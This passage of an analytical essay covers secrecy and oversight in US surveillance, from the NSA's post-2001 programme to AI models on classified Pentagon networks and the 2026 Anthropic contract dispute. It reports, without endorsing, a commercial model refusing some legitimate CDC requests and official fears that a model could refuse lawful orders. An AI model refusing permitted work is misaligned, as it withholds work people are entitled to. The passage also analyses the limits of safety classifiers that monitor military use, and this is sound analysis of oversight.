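Yoo left in May 2003, and Patrick Philbin, a colleague who knew telecommunications law, took over. When Philbin read the opinions, he noticed that they omitted the wartime section. In August he told Ashcroft that the reasoning had problems but the conclusions probably did not. He then pressed for Goldsmith to be told about the programme. Addington made him justify the request, and the White House did not clear Goldsmith until November.

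In December Goldsmith and Philbin warned Addington and the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, that the programme might not survive in its existing form. Goldsmith asked them to clear James Comey, the deputy attorney general, and they resisted until late January. By early March the three lawyers had concluded that Yoo's opinions did not cover part of what the NSA was doing. The current authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. Ashcroft was in intensive care, so the decision fell to Comey, who refused to certify the programme unless the White House changed it.

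Cheney told Comey that he was putting thousands of lives at risk. On 10 March the White House briefed congressional leaders on the dispute without inviting anyone from the Justice Department, and by Gonzales's account the leaders agreed that the programme should continue. That evening Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature. Ashcroft refused, pointed out that Comey was in charge, and complained that the White House had not let him tell his own chief of staff about the programme.

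Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. Comey spoke to Bush on 12 March and inferred from his answers that nobody had fully explained the legal problem to the president, although White House staff had known of it since December. Bush then agreed to changes. The released text hides most of the details, but the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, drawing on documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, reports that the dispute partly concerned bulk records of emails. Bush suspended the collection of those records, and the NSA resumed it in July under an order from Judge Kollar-Kotelly.

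In May 2004 Goldsmith and Philbin finished a 108-page opinion that gave the programme a new legal basis, Congress's authorisation of military force after the 2001 attacks. Most of the surveillance survived the lawyers' review. If the White House had let them into the programme at the start, it would have faced their objections in private and probably without a threat of mass resignations. It might also have had to give up some collection in the months when officials most feared another attack.

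### Leads that agents could not trace

Secrecy also affected the people meant to use the NSA's information. The NSA sent the FBI "tippers", which were mostly American telephone numbers that had been in contact with suspected terrorists or their associates. To protect the source, a small team at FBI headquarters rewrote each tip at a lower classification before passing it to a field office. Agents learned little about where a tip came from or who the foreign suspect was, and they could not use the tip in court.

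Agents complained that the tips were vague. Under FBI rules, agents needed specific facts to open a national security investigation, and many were not confident that an unexplained telephone number was enough. In 2003 headquarters took over the job of demanding subscribers' names from telephone companies. It made these demands under an administrative file instead of an investigation, which broke FBI policy. The investigators found no deliberate evasion, but the FBI did not correct the practice until November 2006. The Justice Department also created a less demanding kind of inquiry, the threat assessment, partly to give agents a proper way to handle the tips.

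In early 2006, the FBI did two studies of how useful the leads were. It counted a lead as significant if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. In a sample of leads from October 2001 to December 2005, 1.2 per cent were significant. The second study looked at every lead from email records between August 2004 and January 2006 and found no significant ones. The released report omits the total number of leads, so the public cannot work out how many were significant.

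These figures reflect the NSA's method more than the secrecy. Most people who have spoken to a suspect's contact are not terrorists, and agents would have found the same innocent subscribers even if they had known exactly where the numbers came from. The ban on using tips in court may also have done little harm, since none of the field agents interviewed by the five inspectors general could name a case it had damaged. More background would mainly have helped agents decide which leads to pursue first. Some agents complained that headquarters did not rank the leads properly and that the programme's special status kept field managers from doing so themselves.

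The FBI's experience at the NSA supports this view. From February 2003, a group of FBI staff called Team 10 worked there full-time. They commented on draft reports, added information from FBI files and explained what field offices did with the tips. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the reports and leads improved as a result. The arrangement sacrificed little secrecy because the staff worked inside the NSA's buildings.

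At the CIA, too many senior managers were cleared for the programme and too few of the analysts and officers who could have used its reports. Those analysts and officers had other urgent work and easier sources to consult. They received no formal training after their first briefing, and some were surprised at how little guidance followed. The CIA's inspector general concluded that these problems kept the agency from making full use of the programme, and suggested that having a single responsible manager might have reduced them. The CIA never systematically tracked what the reports achieved, so it is not known how much more the agency could have gained from them.

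### The defence of the programme

Hayden thought that counting successful leads was the wrong way to judge the programme. He said it was valuable partly because it showed that al-Qaeda had a smaller presence in the United States than officials had feared. Other officials compared it to an early warning system, which may be worth having even if it has not yet detected an attack. Mueller told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that a low rate of useful leads did not prove that a programme was weak.

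They had a point, since a single lead that stopped a major attack would outweigh thousands of wasted interviews. But while a programme that finds nothing may offer reassurance that there is little to find, it may also be looking in the wrong place. Every agency cited the same few successes to the five inspectors general. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined five of the most frequently cited cases and found that the programme's information had led to useful action in some, but that its role in others was unclear. It concluded that the programme generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

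Hayden also told the Senate in 2006 that the programme would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, if it had existed in time. He may be right, but the CIA already knew in 2000 that both men were linked to al-Qaeda and that at least one of them had entered the United States. It did not make sure the FBI knew. The two agencies might also have located the men if they had been less secretive with each other.

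Hiding the programme from its targets makes sense because people who know which calls the NSA can intercept may stop making them. Gonzales used national security to justify keeping lawyers out as well. He told investigators that the White House had to limit access to people "who were absolutely essential", and that extra lawyers were less useful than extra operational staff because all lawyers would "have opinions". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General answered that a few more lawyers would not have endangered a secret that so many operational staff already knew.

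A lawyer did eventually help to expose the programme. Thomas Tamm, who worked in the office that prepared applications to the surveillance court, told Newsweek in 2008 that he had contacted The New York Times in 2004. The paper published its story in December 2005. This seems to support Gonzales, but the White House had never cleared Tamm for the programme. He had grown suspicious because some applications went by a special route to the chief judge alone. That route existed because the other judges and most of the office's lawyers were not allowed to know about the programme. Baker had to ask colleagues to change their applications without telling them why, and some cases had to go to other lawyers because the first ones would not sign.

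### An obstacle that also found mistakes

The White House treated oversight mainly as something that could slow or stop the programme, and sometimes it did. In January 2007 a judge of the surveillance court let NSA officials choose which foreign telephone numbers and email addresses to monitor, subject to later review. When the order came up for renewal, a different judge, Roger Vinson, ruled that FISA reserved that choice for the court. The procedure that followed was more laborious, and for about three months, until Congress changed the law in August, the NSA could monitor only a fraction of the foreign targets it wanted.

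But overseers also found mistakes that the people running the programme had missed, including some that had weakened it. In 2005, in an audit meant to protect Americans' privacy, the NSA's inspector general compared the American telephone numbers and email addresses that officials had approved for monitoring with those the agency was actually monitoring. The agency was still monitoring some that officials had ordered it to drop, and had added others through typing errors. It had also failed to start monitoring some approved numbers and addresses belonging to suspects. In a later sample, every American target met the programme's own criteria.

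An overseer who depends on the agency's own account can still miss a great deal. From May 2006 the surveillance court allowed the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk, on condition that analysts searched them only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The NSA also compared the records every day with an "alert list", and told the court that all the numbers on it met this standard. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that most did not. The judges had renewed the order for more than two years based on a false description. In March 2009 the court stopped the NSA from searching the records without its permission, except when lives were in immediate danger.

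The White House had a more open alternative from the start. In the days after the 2001 attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help it draft an amendment to FISA that would let the president order surveillance without a court's approval. The NSA's general counsel asked Gonzales about this on 20 September, and the five inspectors general found no record of a reply. A public debate might have alerted al-Qaeda to a gap in the NSA's coverage, but Congress could have widened the president's powers without describing how the NSA would use them. Legislators were receptive, and passed the Patriot Act that October. When Congress finally amended FISA in 2007 and 2008, it gave the government broader powers than the government had claimed under the secret programme.

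## AI models on classified networks: what secrecy does to their performance

After 2001, the NSA protected its sources by giving FBI agents telephone numbers with little explanation, and many agents did not know what to do with them. American defence and intelligence agencies now face a similar difficulty with AI. They want to use commercial models to work through secret reports, but they have to keep those reports from most employees of the companies that make the models and from many of the agencies' own staff.

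The AI models on classified networks are mainly large language models, which answer questions and write text or software. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell these models openly, so the secrecy protects the government's documents and questions rather than the technology. Because of this secrecy, the government may get new models late and without web access, and developers may learn little about how well their models work on these networks.

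### How a model reaches a classified network

The Pentagon sorts cloud computing services by Impact Level, which depends on how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss could do. DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, sets out the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6, the highest in the guide, covers information classified up to Secret. The guide does not define Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

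A company offering a Level 6 service builds a separate copy of its commercial cloud for the government. The servers must be in a facility approved for classified work and form a closed environment, which users reach through the military's Secret network. DISA assesses the service, and then the official responsible for each military system must accept the risk of using it. Newcomers cannot get Level 6 approval without a cleared building, but they need a contract that requires the clearance before they can get a building cleared.

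AI developers can avoid some of this work by using another company's approved facilities. Anthropic's Claude, for example, reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and servers (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). In May 2026 the War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and 7 networks.

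Most military users work on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had 1.7 million users by the following summer. The Pentagon's AI chief was then still "looking at" higher classification levels for it. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three had approval for Level 5. GenAI.mil is a useful comparison for classified networks because its models go through government security checks but handle no classified information.

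### Delay before new models arrive

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that this is to be "a primary procurement criterion". The delays before OpenAI's models reached Microsoft's government clouds can be worked out from the two companies' announcements and from press reports, chiefly FedScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

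| Model | First release | Arrival on a government cloud | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Top Secret, for testing only, May 2024 | About 14 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Top Secret, early 2025 | About 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Secret and Top Secret, 15 January 2026 | 5 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026, limited preview | Unclassified, 9 September 2026 | 11 weeks |

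The delay in getting models onto classified clouds fell from 14 months to five weeks while the networks remained closed, so secrecy did not require most of the early delay. The first models probably took longer because officials had to approve the whole service before anyone could use it. Some parts of that process are slow, such as the NSA's evaluation of at least three months when a provider wants to manage encryption keys for the military. Adding a newer model to an approved service should be quicker.

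AI tools can be slow to reach unclassified government services too. GPT-5.6 took longer to reach Microsoft's unclassified government cloud than GPT-5.2 took to reach the classified ones, though at first only about 20 companies had GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February 2026. According to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026), the company expected in June to launch it within weeks, but it did not reach users until 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the wait to months of security testing.

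If models improve at a steady rate, a five-week delay puts a user about a tenth of a year's progress behind. That matters little to someone summarising reports but could matter a great deal to a team looking for software flaws before an adversary finds them.

### No web, fewer tools and less help

A model in a closed environment cannot search the web or use outside services. This loss is unavoidable, because a web search could reveal what an analyst is investigating. Agencies can copy public material onto a classified network, but someone has to guess in advance what analysts will need, as someone must under the need-to-know rule.

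Many software tools, by contrast, can run inside the closed network. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a task in several steps using such tools. When Microsoft brought GPT-5.2 to its classified clouds, *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) listed better support for agents as future work. Microsoft's agent service reached the unclassified government cloud that September, but *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) did not mention the Secret or Top Secret clouds. By July, users of GenAI.mil had already built more than 100,000 agents. Classified users seem to have been behind in agents even when they had a recent model, but they could catch up without giving away secrets.

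The effect of a shortage of cleared engineers is harder to judge. A developer can ask any employee to investigate a commercial model's failure, but only employees with clearances can investigate one that involves a secret document. The best person for the job may lack access, as with the A-12's cost reports. When the Pentagon announced the eight agreements, it did not say how many of the companies' engineers had clearances.

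Developers also learn less from classified users. DISA forbids cloud providers to use military data for anything their contracts do not specify. According to German, secure systems often erase questions and answers at the end of a session. This protects secrets, but if a model misreads an abbreviation in a hundred sessions, its developer may never find out. Agencies could keep a record of failures inside the network and let a few cleared engineers study it, much as FBI staff at the NSA commented on draft reports.

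### The analyst who may not see everything

An intelligence analyst would get the most from a model that could search all of an agency's files, but the need-to-know rule exists to stop any one analyst from seeing them all. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the AI company Unstructured, gave the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. She has no need to read reports from secret sources about Chinese military technology, but a model with access to everything could tell her what they contain.

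Suppose she wants to know why an Iraqi militia's drones have started flying farther. Her own files describe the attacks. An informant's report from inside a Chinese engine maker, which she is not allowed to read, records a sale of new engines to the militia's supplier. A model that searched both could explain the change within seconds. But its answer might also reveal that the CIA had a source in the company, even if the model left out the informant's name. And if every analyst could ask such questions, a foreign spy who recruited any one of them could learn the agency's most closely guarded secrets.

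The usual solution is a version of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Engineers convert an agency's files into searchable text, index them by meaning so that a search for "warships" can also find a report about destroyers, and divide them into libraries with different access rights. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches only the libraries she may use and passes the most relevant passages to a model on secure servers. The model answers from those passages and from its ordinary training, which included no secret files.

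This protects the informant, but the Iraq analyst now gets an answer based on the attacks alone. The answer may look complete to her because she doesn't know the engine report exists. Warning her that she was missing a relevant file would help, but it would also hint at a source. The agency could instead let a few people with access to both libraries search them together and pass on what they safely can, but they would have to notice her question among thousands of others. Restricting each model to one agency's files would also preserve gaps in information sharing like the one between the CIA and the FBI before September 2001.

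Some of this loss is unavoidable as long as the informant needs protection. The rest depends on how many files really need separate libraries. The January strategy puts some pressure on officials who withhold data without good reason. They have seven days to justify a refusal to an under secretary, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The deadline may help people who know which data to request, but the Iraq analyst does not know what to ask for.

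### Training models on secret data

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing having AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Officials expected this to make the models more accurate and effective. A model trained on thousands of battlefield reports might recognise patterns that would not appear in the few passages a search returns.

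The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that a copy of a company's model would be trained on the secret data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance.

The danger is that secrets used in training become part of the model. An agency can take a report out of a library or revoke a user's access to it, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it. Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, though not most of it, and nobody can be sure in advance which parts. German's claim that the right questions could draw out the contents of any file used in training is therefore probably too strong. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German as "kind of a Catch-22": a model with too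 much information is dangerous, and one with too little cannot do its job.

An agency could deal with this by restricting the model to people cleared for all of its training data. It would then have to either accept very few users or train a separate model for each compartment. Separate models would each learn from less data, and the agency would have to repeat the training whenever it adopted a newer commercial model. That would make the 30-day target much harder to meet.

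The Pentagon plans to test how well models perform with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, before using secret data. This order is sensible because a mistake would expose no secrets, and the results could show whether special training helps. The most useful test would compare a specially trained model with an ordinary one that can search a good library. If the ordinary model did nearly as well, there would be little reason to risk training on secret data.

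By September 2026 the Pentagon had begun to deploy "military-tuned" models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), though that phrase does not necessarily mean the models were trained on secrets. In December Salesforce launched a product that it says lets agencies train models inside classified networks with no internet connection (*Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries*, Help Net Security, 2026). Such a product could reduce the number of outsiders who need access to the data, but the finished model could still reveal one employee's secrets to another.

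### The October 2026 classification pilot

Retrieval systems use each document's classification to determine who can see it. If an official marks a harmless report Top Secret, the system will hide it from everyone cleared only for Secret, however useful it would be to them.

On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered a pilot programme to use AI in classifying documents. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* quotes him as writing that outdated procedures "are endangering the DoW's ability to achieve its mission". He complained that they led to incorrect classifications and prevented other parts of the department from using vital data. Feinberg was defending a new programme, so he had a reason to describe the old procedures harshly. But he was also the second most senior official in the department that ran them, and he criticised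 them for harming military work, whereas critics of secrecy more often complain about harm to public accountability.

The Air Force developed the Automated Classification Management Environment and has 180 days to begin a small deployment. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the Pentagon's authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which designated officials have traditionally made. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that hundreds of officials have this authority and often classify too much, and that the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

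Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that the memo was right about overclassification. He thought automation could help, but warned that AI might also make mistakes faster than people do. An adversary could work out a secret by combining several harmless-looking documents, or steal newly shared information from an ally with weaker security. A retrieval system would make such mistakes worse, because it could show a wrongly released report to thousands of people the same day. Wallin also questioned whether the pilot was long enough.

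### Is the same model worse inside?

The clearest way to measure the effect of secrecy would be to give the same model the same tasks inside and outside a classified network. Neither the Pentagon's announcement of the eight agreements nor Microsoft's announcement of GPT-5.2 for classified clouds includes such a comparison. The Pentagon says GenAI.mil has cut many tasks "from months to days", but that platform is unclassified, and the announcement gives no measurements.

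DISA expects a Level 6 service to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial one. A model should therefore summarise a document about as well on a classified network as in the commercial service, if the version and settings are the same. It will probably do worse on questions that need recent public information, and on long tasks if it lacks the usual tools. It has an advantage over any public model on questions about secret documents, which the public model cannot read.

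For an agency with secret files, putting a model on a classified network is likely to be better than having no model there. It is much less certain how far current deployments fall short of what a closed network would allow. The Pentagon could measure part of the gap without revealing anything sensitive by running the same unclassified questions on a classified and an unclassified network and publishing the scores. It could run them first with web access and tools switched off on the unclassified network, then with them switched on. Equal scores in the first round would show that the model itself works as well on the classified network, and the second round would show how much it loses without the web and outside tools.

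## AI contracts with the Pentagon: who can check classified uses

Comparing a model's scores inside and outside a classified network could show how well it works on that network, but not what people use it for. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fell out over two possible uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon then turned to companies that accepted broader terms. OpenAI and Google say they oppose these uses too, but very few people outside the government can find out what the military does with a model on a classified network.

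### The break with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, sets out undisputed facts. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its rules for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

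That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar condition in every contract for AI services. In February Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told technology executives at the White House that the military wanted their models at every classification level. Officials wanted the models without the usual company restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relays a Reuters report. xAI agreed that month to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

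On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps dangerous suppliers out of military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

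Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label about an hour later and formalised it under two laws on 3 March.

### Replacing Claude

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. It published parts of the text the next day and on 2 March added stronger wording on surveillance of Americans. Google extended an existing contract to classified work in late April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. SpaceX by then included xAI. The Pentagon later added Oracle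 as the eighth company, according to *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis from Fudan University based mainly on American press reports and official statements.

Moving the work off Claude took longer than the six months Hegseth had allowed, which ran out in late August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved. He said all work on the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform the military uses to organise intelligence and pick targets, had moved months earlier.

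On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, quotes people who said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They described Claude as embedded in Maven. Michael had a reason to present the move as nearly finished, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell when Maven stopped using Claude. Anthropic could not have told them either, because it could not see how the military used its model.

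Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whichever company made it. He has a point, because a sole supplier can fall behind its rivals or disagree with its customer. But having several suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to replace any company that insists on limits.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk in the law Hegseth had used, which is the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

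On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even if the company meant no harm. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law targeted hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a security risk for openly enforcing a restriction the government disliked.

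Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. In late November the request was still pending and both rulings stood, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but the wider federal ban remained blocked.

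### Is a supplier's influence a danger?

The Pentagon holds that the law already limits what soldiers and intelligence officers may do, and that a private company should not add limits of its own. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that officers would have to telephone the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. Writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that letting a company keep such control creates operational uncertainty, and that Lin had given this too little weight.

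The memo wrongly claimed that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model after delivering it to a classified system. The government largely abandoned this argument in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

The Pentagon's argument is stronger when applied to training, which happens before delivery, because a model that has learned to refuse some tasks might refuse at a bad moment. The appeals judges accepted this. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes their worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". The refusals that the government cited most in California were much less dramatic. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin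 found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The weapons argument is partly about effectiveness, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target has failed. Anthropic knew Claude's weaknesses better than most of its customers did, though it also had a reputation for caution to protect.

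Tests could settle some of this dispute. Cloud companies and the Pentagon already test each new Claude model on realistic requests before it is used in operations, without Anthropic's supervision. The same tests could measure how often a model refuses a lawful order and how often it picks a wrong target. They would miss some rare failures, as they would with any supplier's model.

### What each developer can see and stop

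The public evidence about these contracts is uneven. For Anthropic, it comes from a court record; for OpenAI, from passages the company chose to publish; and for Google, mostly from journalists citing people familiar with the contract. The table shows what each developer can reportedly see and stop on classified systems.

| Developer | Evidence | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
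| Anthropic, before its removal | Facts undisputed in court | Neither users' requests nor the risk scores that a built-in monitor gives them | Nothing after delivery, though it can train a model to refuse tasks beforehand |
| OpenAI | Published contract passages and the company's description | Enough, it says, to verify that the military respects its limits | It says it controls its safety software and could end the contract after a violation |
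| Google | Press reports and a spokesperson's statement | Not public | No veto over lawful government decisions |

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and updates. The software includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, with help from its own security-cleared staff.

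That would be a much better view than Anthropic had, but a classifier can assess only what passes through it. Suppose an officer asks a model to rank 200 telephone numbers by how suspicious their owners' movements look. The classifier might identify this as surveillance, but it could not determine whether the owners were Americans unless the request included that information. It also could not detect what the officer did with the list. A cleared engineer could ask the officer, but the officer might not be allowed to answer. The passages OpenAI has published do not make clear whether the software can block a request or only flag it, or whom OpenAI may tell if it finds a violation.

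OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would have to carry the model on board. But a model can still contribute to a weapon from a distance. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes a successful entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling swarms of drones. Its makers planned to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones. This need not break OpenAI's rule, since a person gives the orders, but it shows how hard it may be to say where a model's part in a weapon begins.

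The contract's wording is also open to dispute. It lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The ban is therefore only as strict as those rules. The main Pentagon directive sets a flexible standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Fudan University notes that Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the policy needed updating. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change could not loosen it. But the published passages give a version date only for the weapons directive.

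Google's terms appear looser. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The contract reportedly describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this wording is not legally binding, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract.

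The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work* reports that a Google spokesperson confirmed the amended contract to Bloomberg but described it as access to commercial models without custom work. Both accounts could be right, since changing a filter's settings may not count as custom work. More than 600 Google employees had urged the company to refuse all classified work, because its representatives could not know how the military used the technology.

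A developer has more power before it signs a contract, because once it has agreed to allow all lawful uses on a network it cannot see, it mostly has to trust its customer. Google dropped out of the drone contest after an internal ethics review, although its official reason was a lack of resources.

The Pentagon's willingness to sign with OpenAI is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. OpenAI can update its safety software while the military is using the models, so it has more influence over an operation in progress than Anthropic had. National Law Review points out that, under the appeals court's reading, even an ordinary developer that can issue software updates might count as a supply chain risk. In the California case, the government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. That may be a reason to choose another supplier, but it does not show that suppliers'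 safety checks are dangerous in general.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Even a company that runs the servers may not know what its customer is doing on them. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines.

That August, The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The recordings came from mass surveillance of Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened another review. In September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's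 defence ministry.

Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers kept it from looking at the stored material, so its investigators relied on business records, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. The company enforced its rules only after people on the customer's side had talked to journalists. By then, The Guardian reported, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere.

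This happened on a commercial cloud. A supplier would probably find an American classified network harder to check, because fewer of its employees would have access and a source who described the work to a reporter could go to prison. OpenAI's classifiers might have detected something that Microsoft's billing records did not show. But Microsoft's view was limited because it had promised to protect its customer's privacy, and a military customer has even stronger reasons to demand such a promise.

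### Deeks's double black box

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, describes the wider problem as two black boxes. One is the AI model, whose reasoning even its developers cannot fully explain, and the other is the national security establishment, whose decisions the public cannot see. When a model recommends a building as a target, the officer using it may not know why, and legislators may not know that the officer used one.

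The usual overseers need access to the institution and enough technical skill to question the model. Those who lack either may have to accept the agency's account, as the surveillance court did with the NSA's telephone records. Deeks suggested in an earlier article that technology companies could stand in for the public, because they sometimes see secret activity that outsiders cannot. The court record on Claude casts doubt on that idea. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to what she suggested, if its staff can see enough and have somewhere to take a complaint.

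According to Fudan University, investigators looking into a strike that killed civilians would need to know whether the target data was out of date, whether a model had raised the target's priority, how much time the human reviewer had, and whether anyone had kept the records. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that the military used Maven in a campaign against Iran that involved 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that pace, a person may approve each target without being able to examine many of them closely.

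On 28 February an explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people. The Associated Press reported that an American strike on a neighbouring military site was the likely cause. Fudan University does not attribute the deaths to AI, because there is no public evidence that a model was involved. But outsiders could not rule out AI involvement without seeing how the military chose its targets.

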